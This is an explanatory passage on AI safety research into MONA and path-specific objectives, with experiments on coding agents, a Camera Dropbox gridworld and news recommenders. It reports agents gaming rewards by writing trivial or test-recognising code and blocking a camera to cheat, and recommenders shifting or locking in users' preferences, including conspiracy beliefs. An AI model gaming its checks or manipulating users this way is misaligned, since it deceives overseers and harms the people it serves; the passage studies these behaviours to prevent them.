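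Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the reward it was optimising, while MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests.

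Longer plans were easier to study on a four-by-four grid, where an agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Approval was calculated from how well an agent with the intended goal could do from each position. The fully myopic agent did not learn to block the camera, and cheating became more common as the planning horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good results without cheating. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating.

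*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives final figures for a neural network version of this experiment. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath, an independent researcher, took these figures from data DeepMind released and did not repeat the full training, so they are not an independent replication.

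The near-perfect result also relied on approval computed from the intended behaviour. Heath replaced that approval signal with classifiers that had learned from examples which moves tend to precede good behaviour and which tend to precede cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Longer training could make it more competent or bring the cheating back. In DeepMind's own experiments, multi-step reward hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes instead of an overseer's forecast.

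### What short-sightedness leaves unsolved

MONA does not address faults that earn a reward within a single step. A chatbot, for example, can get a good rating immediately by flattering a user, without planning ahead. In the blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their agent in the programming experiment sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, although the penalty for long programs made this a poor strategy. Developers can limit the damage by making each step small enough to judge, but they have to know how much harm one step could do.

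Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control its approval, for instance by making a bad action sound promising. A commenter on the post asked whether such training would just teach an agent to impress its judges without accomplishing anything. The reply was that, for the fairly weak computer-using agents the commenter had in mind, an overseer who approved a wrong click would see the result in the agent's history and approve going back. This answers the worry about careless judges better than the one about persuasion, since a judge the agent has misled may see nothing to correct.

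Performance may suffer too. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent earns at least as much reward as a given expert if the approval for each action equals the reward that expert would go on to collect after it. But the agent may miss excellent strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Their example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A baffling move that wins is good in Go because the reward is winning. When the reward is unreliable, however, a baffling plan that scores well may be harmful, and Farquhar and colleagues are willing to miss some excellent strategies to avoid harmful ones.

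Removing an incentive from training does not guarantee that an agent will behave safely. A harmful plan might look best to the overseer at every step. An agent might also have picked up long-term goals during training and choose actions that commit its later selves to them, a concern that Farquhar and colleagues credit largely to the researcher Richard Ngo. The unit tests suggest that the protection could also fail if developers train several MONA agents and keep whichever achieves the best long-run results. That selection acts as an outer loop, and it could favour agents that happen to manipulate people, even though no agent's own training rewarded manipulation.

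Google DeepMind (2025) included MONA in an outline of its safety work as a way to keep AI systems' long-term planning understandable to humans. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of that time, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct. They wanted it tested on tasks not chosen for being easy to cheat, but the core team had moved on to other work.

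## Rewarding only the effects that do not pass through the user

Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA, by limiting an agent to the current step, removes the agent's incentive to control anything later, including things its designers would be happy for it to control. Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues had proposed in 2022, are more selective. The agent can plan any number of steps ahead, but its score excludes anything it gains by changing one protected part of the world, such as a user's tastes.

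### What needs protecting

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Something can also be subtle without being vague. A share price, for instance, can be delicate for a trading program because the law may forbid moving it on purpose. The code that computes an agent's reward is delicate because an agent that rewrote it could also delete the penalty for doing so.

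Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves even as others pull them in many directions.

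An agent without this incentive also does not try to keep the user unchanged, whereas an agent penalised for any change would. If a user picks up an interest in gardening from a friend, the agent without the incentive starts showing gardening posts.

### Building the objective

The construction has four steps:

1. Designers split the state of the world at each time $t$ into a delicate part $Z_t$ and a robust part $S_t$, which covers everything else. For a recommender, $Z_t$ might be the user's tastes and $S_t$ how often they visit.
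2. In the causal diagram, they cut every arrow into the delicate part from the agent's present and later actions. They also cut the arrows from the robust part into the delicate part, because a post could otherwise affect tastes indirectly, for instance by making the user stay longer.
3. They fill in the delicate part with the values it would have had if the agent had taken some default action $\bar a$.
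4. They work out how much reward the agent's actual action would earn with those values in place.

The score of an action $a$ is then

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a} - \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\bar a}.$$

The first term is the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate state takes the values $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ it would have had under the default action. The second term is the total reward under the default action. It is the same for every $a$, so it does not affect which action scores best.

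The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of swap to test an agent, but here the swap is part of the agent's objective. No path now runs from the action through $Z$ to the score, so the graphical test rules out an incentive to control $Z$. But the designers cut the arrows only in the model that computes the score, so the agent's actions still affect the user in the real world.

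### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes too much time and earns a reward of only 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can get through only by pushing them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, but a penalty of 11 for pushing would reduce its reward to −1. That penalty is easy to write, but nobody knows what the penalty should be for changing someone's beliefs or tastes.

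The path-specific agent does not need the penalty. Its designers treat the person's position as delicate and score every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Under this scoring, pushing the person does not open the short way, so the short way earns 0 and the agent takes the long way, which earns 1.

If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes that as given in its next decision and goes the short way. The researchers tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then went the short way, which gave it an average reward of 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

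### Estimating what would have happened

To score an action, designers need to know what would happen if the robust part of the world responded to that action while the delicate part responded to the default. Experiments generally cannot show this. Suppose a post makes a user stay longer, and the longer visit both brings more clicks and changes the user's tastes. The objective counts the clicks but not the change in tastes, so the visit would have to be long when calculating clicks and short when calculating tastes. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that experiments cannot measure an effect when a variable, like the length of the visit, lies on both a counted path and a blocked one. The problem does not arise for effects within a single time step. For longer-term effects, designers need further assumptions, which they can build into a simulator but which may not hold for real users.

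Farquhar and colleagues suggest three approximations:

| Method | Values filled in for the delicate state | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that a trusted default policy would lead to from the present state | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | Those that follow from a rule for how the state changes naturally | Knowledge of that natural change |
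| Fixed state | Its present value, held constant | A record of that value, and little expected change |

The policy baseline is the most principled of these. All three remove the incentive even when the estimate is wrong, as long as the filled-in values do not depend, even indirectly, on the agent's current action. But a poor estimate can still lead to poor choices, as the invented two-post recommender shows. With the user's tastes fixed, it shows topic A twice, for a score of 1.2. If the designers use a default policy that picks topics at random, that policy shows B first half the time, so the filled-in chance of a click on B in the second round is 0.65, the average of 0.4 and 0.9. Showing A and then B now scores 0.6 + 0.65 = 1.25 and becomes the best choice. Its true score is only 1.0, because a user who was shown A first has a 0.4 chance of clicking on B.

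### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender with 100 random seeds. They treated users' tastes as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender should not try to change what people like but may win their loyalty with good service. They applied the new objective through population-based training, copying the learners that would have done best with the filled-in tastes rather than those that did best with the tastes users had actually developed. The policy baseline used random recommendations, the state baseline assumed that each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step, and the fixed state was the users' original tastes.

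All three versions reduced the drift in tastes by similar amounts, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning, but it ended with more drift as its accuracy improved.

None of the methods stopped users' tastes from drifting. Users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows each user the same topics more often. The tastes are therefore not stable, and removing the incentive removes only part of the harm. The researchers also knew the exact rules by which the tastes changed, which a real platform would not.

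### Earlier designs as special cases

Several earlier proposals are path-specific objectives that differ in which state they treat as delicate and which values they fill in for it. The frozen preference model holds the user's tastes fixed, and current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function fixed. Counterfactual reward and decoupled approval both use a policy baseline, which for decoupled approval is a second action drawn independently from the agent's own policy.

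Context swapping fits less closely because its baseline is the other copies of the environment, which become less like the situation in which the agent has to decide. Learners also eventually return to the same copy, so context swapping only weakens the incentive. Each of these designs needs the protected state to be stable, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues say earlier researchers had not acknowledged.

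### Side effects that look like manipulation

Farquhar and colleagues see no general way to prove that a state is stable, though one example is enough to prove that it is unstable. As with Carey's persuasive videos, a recommender with a path-specific objective would still show a user radicalising articles if those articles also interested the user most.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that the problem goes beyond unlucky side effects. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and profits when players buy weapons. Losing to a stronger opponent with a flashy, expensive mace convinces a player that the mace is better than a cheaper sword, although the two are equally good. The designers therefore have the program predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

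But watching the mace in use also teaches the player how to fight with one. The program now has to predict what someone with mace skills and the original ranking would buy, and its data include no such player. The data fit equally well with the theory that rankings drive purchases and the theory that skills do. The fix works if the program learns the first theory. If it learns the second, it will keep choosing opponents with maces, exactly as if it were trying to change the ranking. More varied data might include a few players who learned mace skills without changing their ranking, but these could be very unusual people. For example, if one were an artist who bought the mace for its looks, the program would base its treatment of everyone on the artist.

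In the comments on the post, the researchers who had defined the incentive agreed that its absence does not protect a variable from side effects. They had added "instrumental" to its name to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because the program can learn to act as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. This seems right, and it follows from the measurement problem. The proof applies to an agent that optimises the correct path-specific score. A trained system optimises an estimate of that score, and the data may not distinguish a good estimate from a bad one.

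Designers could treat the player's skills as delicate too. One commenter reasoned that each such addition makes the program worse at increasing sales, until it does no better than choosing opponents at random. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that where to stop is partly a moral decision. Their choice to leave loyalty unprotected is open to dispute, since people can also keep returning to a service out of compulsion.

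Training can also introduce an incentive that the diagram misses, as in the Q-learning example, where the diagram shows no incentive if only part of the program counts as the agent. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in actor-critic methods, where one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them by predicting reward. A path-specific recommender built this way would need a critic that learns from the path-specific score rather than from real clicks.

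### Does no incentive mean no intent?

Farquhar and colleagues say that their agent does not intend to affect the delicate state, based on a 2018 definition of intention by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) find faults in part of that definition. For example, it can imply that a recommender intends its user to fall asleep with the app running, even if the recommender has no influence over whether that happens.

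Under their replacement definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

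Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. This is the same graphical test as for an instrumental control incentive, so cutting the path does remove intention in their sense. But the path must be absent from the agent's own model of the world, which may differ from its designers' diagram. Their definition also covers only what lawyers call direct intent. It leaves out indirect intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain to follow, such as the burning of the car, which Bob knew would happen. A company whose recommender predictably radicalises people could not excuse itself by showing that the diagram contains no path through radicalisation to the recommender's utility.

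The definition also suggests a way to test whether a trained system intends an outcome, by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about taking aspirin, it told them to call an ambulance. When the user added that one was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get an ambulance there. The test can mislead, though. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused once the user claimed to know how to make it already, which, taken at face value, would imply that it had intended to teach them.

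### Which preferences should count?

A path-specific objective still has to score actions by somebody's preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine whose preferences to use, with a model in which a person's reward function can change over time and the AI can influence it. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, while the believer rates it at +100. Converting Bob therefore loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in every later one, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will always convert him if there are three or more rounds. Neither the natural Bob nor the believer is right by definition, and Carroll and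 colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a change that seems desirable if the story were different.

They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections to the change count for nothing |
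| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | It cannot improve on natural change and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural development alone | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays at once |
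| Privileged reward | One judgement that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

All eight either allow unwanted influence or are too cautious to be of much use. This does not contradict the 2022 proof, because Carroll and colleagues count as influence any departure from how the person would have changed without the AI, including side effects.

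The lock-in problem arises when Bob starts out believing in conspiracy theories. An AI that maximises his initial reward keeps showing them to him, and if he stops believing, it converts him again. Retraining the AI on his latest preferences may not help, because a believer will ask for more conspiracy theories.

Whether this objection applies to path-specific objectives depends on when the designers freeze the preferences. The fixed-state version of the recommender experiment used the users' original tastes throughout, so the objection applies to it. In the general method, each decision starts from the preferences the person has at that moment. If Bob stops believing, the next decision uses his new judgement, and the AI has no reason to win him back. The AI also wouldn't convert a Bob who starts in his natural state, because doing so would lose it 100 now and its score would leave out the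 later gains.

But if Bob already believes, the AI earns 100 at every decision by giving him what he currently wants, and this keeps him a believer. A trusted baseline policy does not solve the problem if it also restarts from Bob's present state. Carroll and colleagues class the 2022 method with natural shifts, but their formula for that objective follows how Bob would have developed without the AI from the beginning, so it excludes the AI's influence. Restarting at each decision includes that influence, because every accidental change becomes part of the next starting point. Restarting also lets the ice-cream agent use the short way once somebody is in the river.

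### Setting a limit on influence

A more recent proposal limits how much a system changes people, whether or not it has an incentive to. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare a person's expected preferences $\theta_t$ under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, using some measure of distance $d$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}.$$

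The budget $B$ limits the total influence over time. Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit, $\delta_{\max}$, as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap at any one moment. Because the constraint also counts side effects, it could restrain the recommender that radicalises people by accident, which a path-specific objective could not. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, and they leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open.

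The baseline is the hardest of these to settle. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some uses and a human tutor for education. They also warn that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences already reflect harm, as in addiction or discrimination. The formula also has a weakness because it compares averages. If designers applied it to a whole population, a recommender that pushed left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right by the same amount could leave the average unchanged and use none of its budget. Applying it to each person would avoid this problem, but would require forecasting how each of them would have changed without the recommender.
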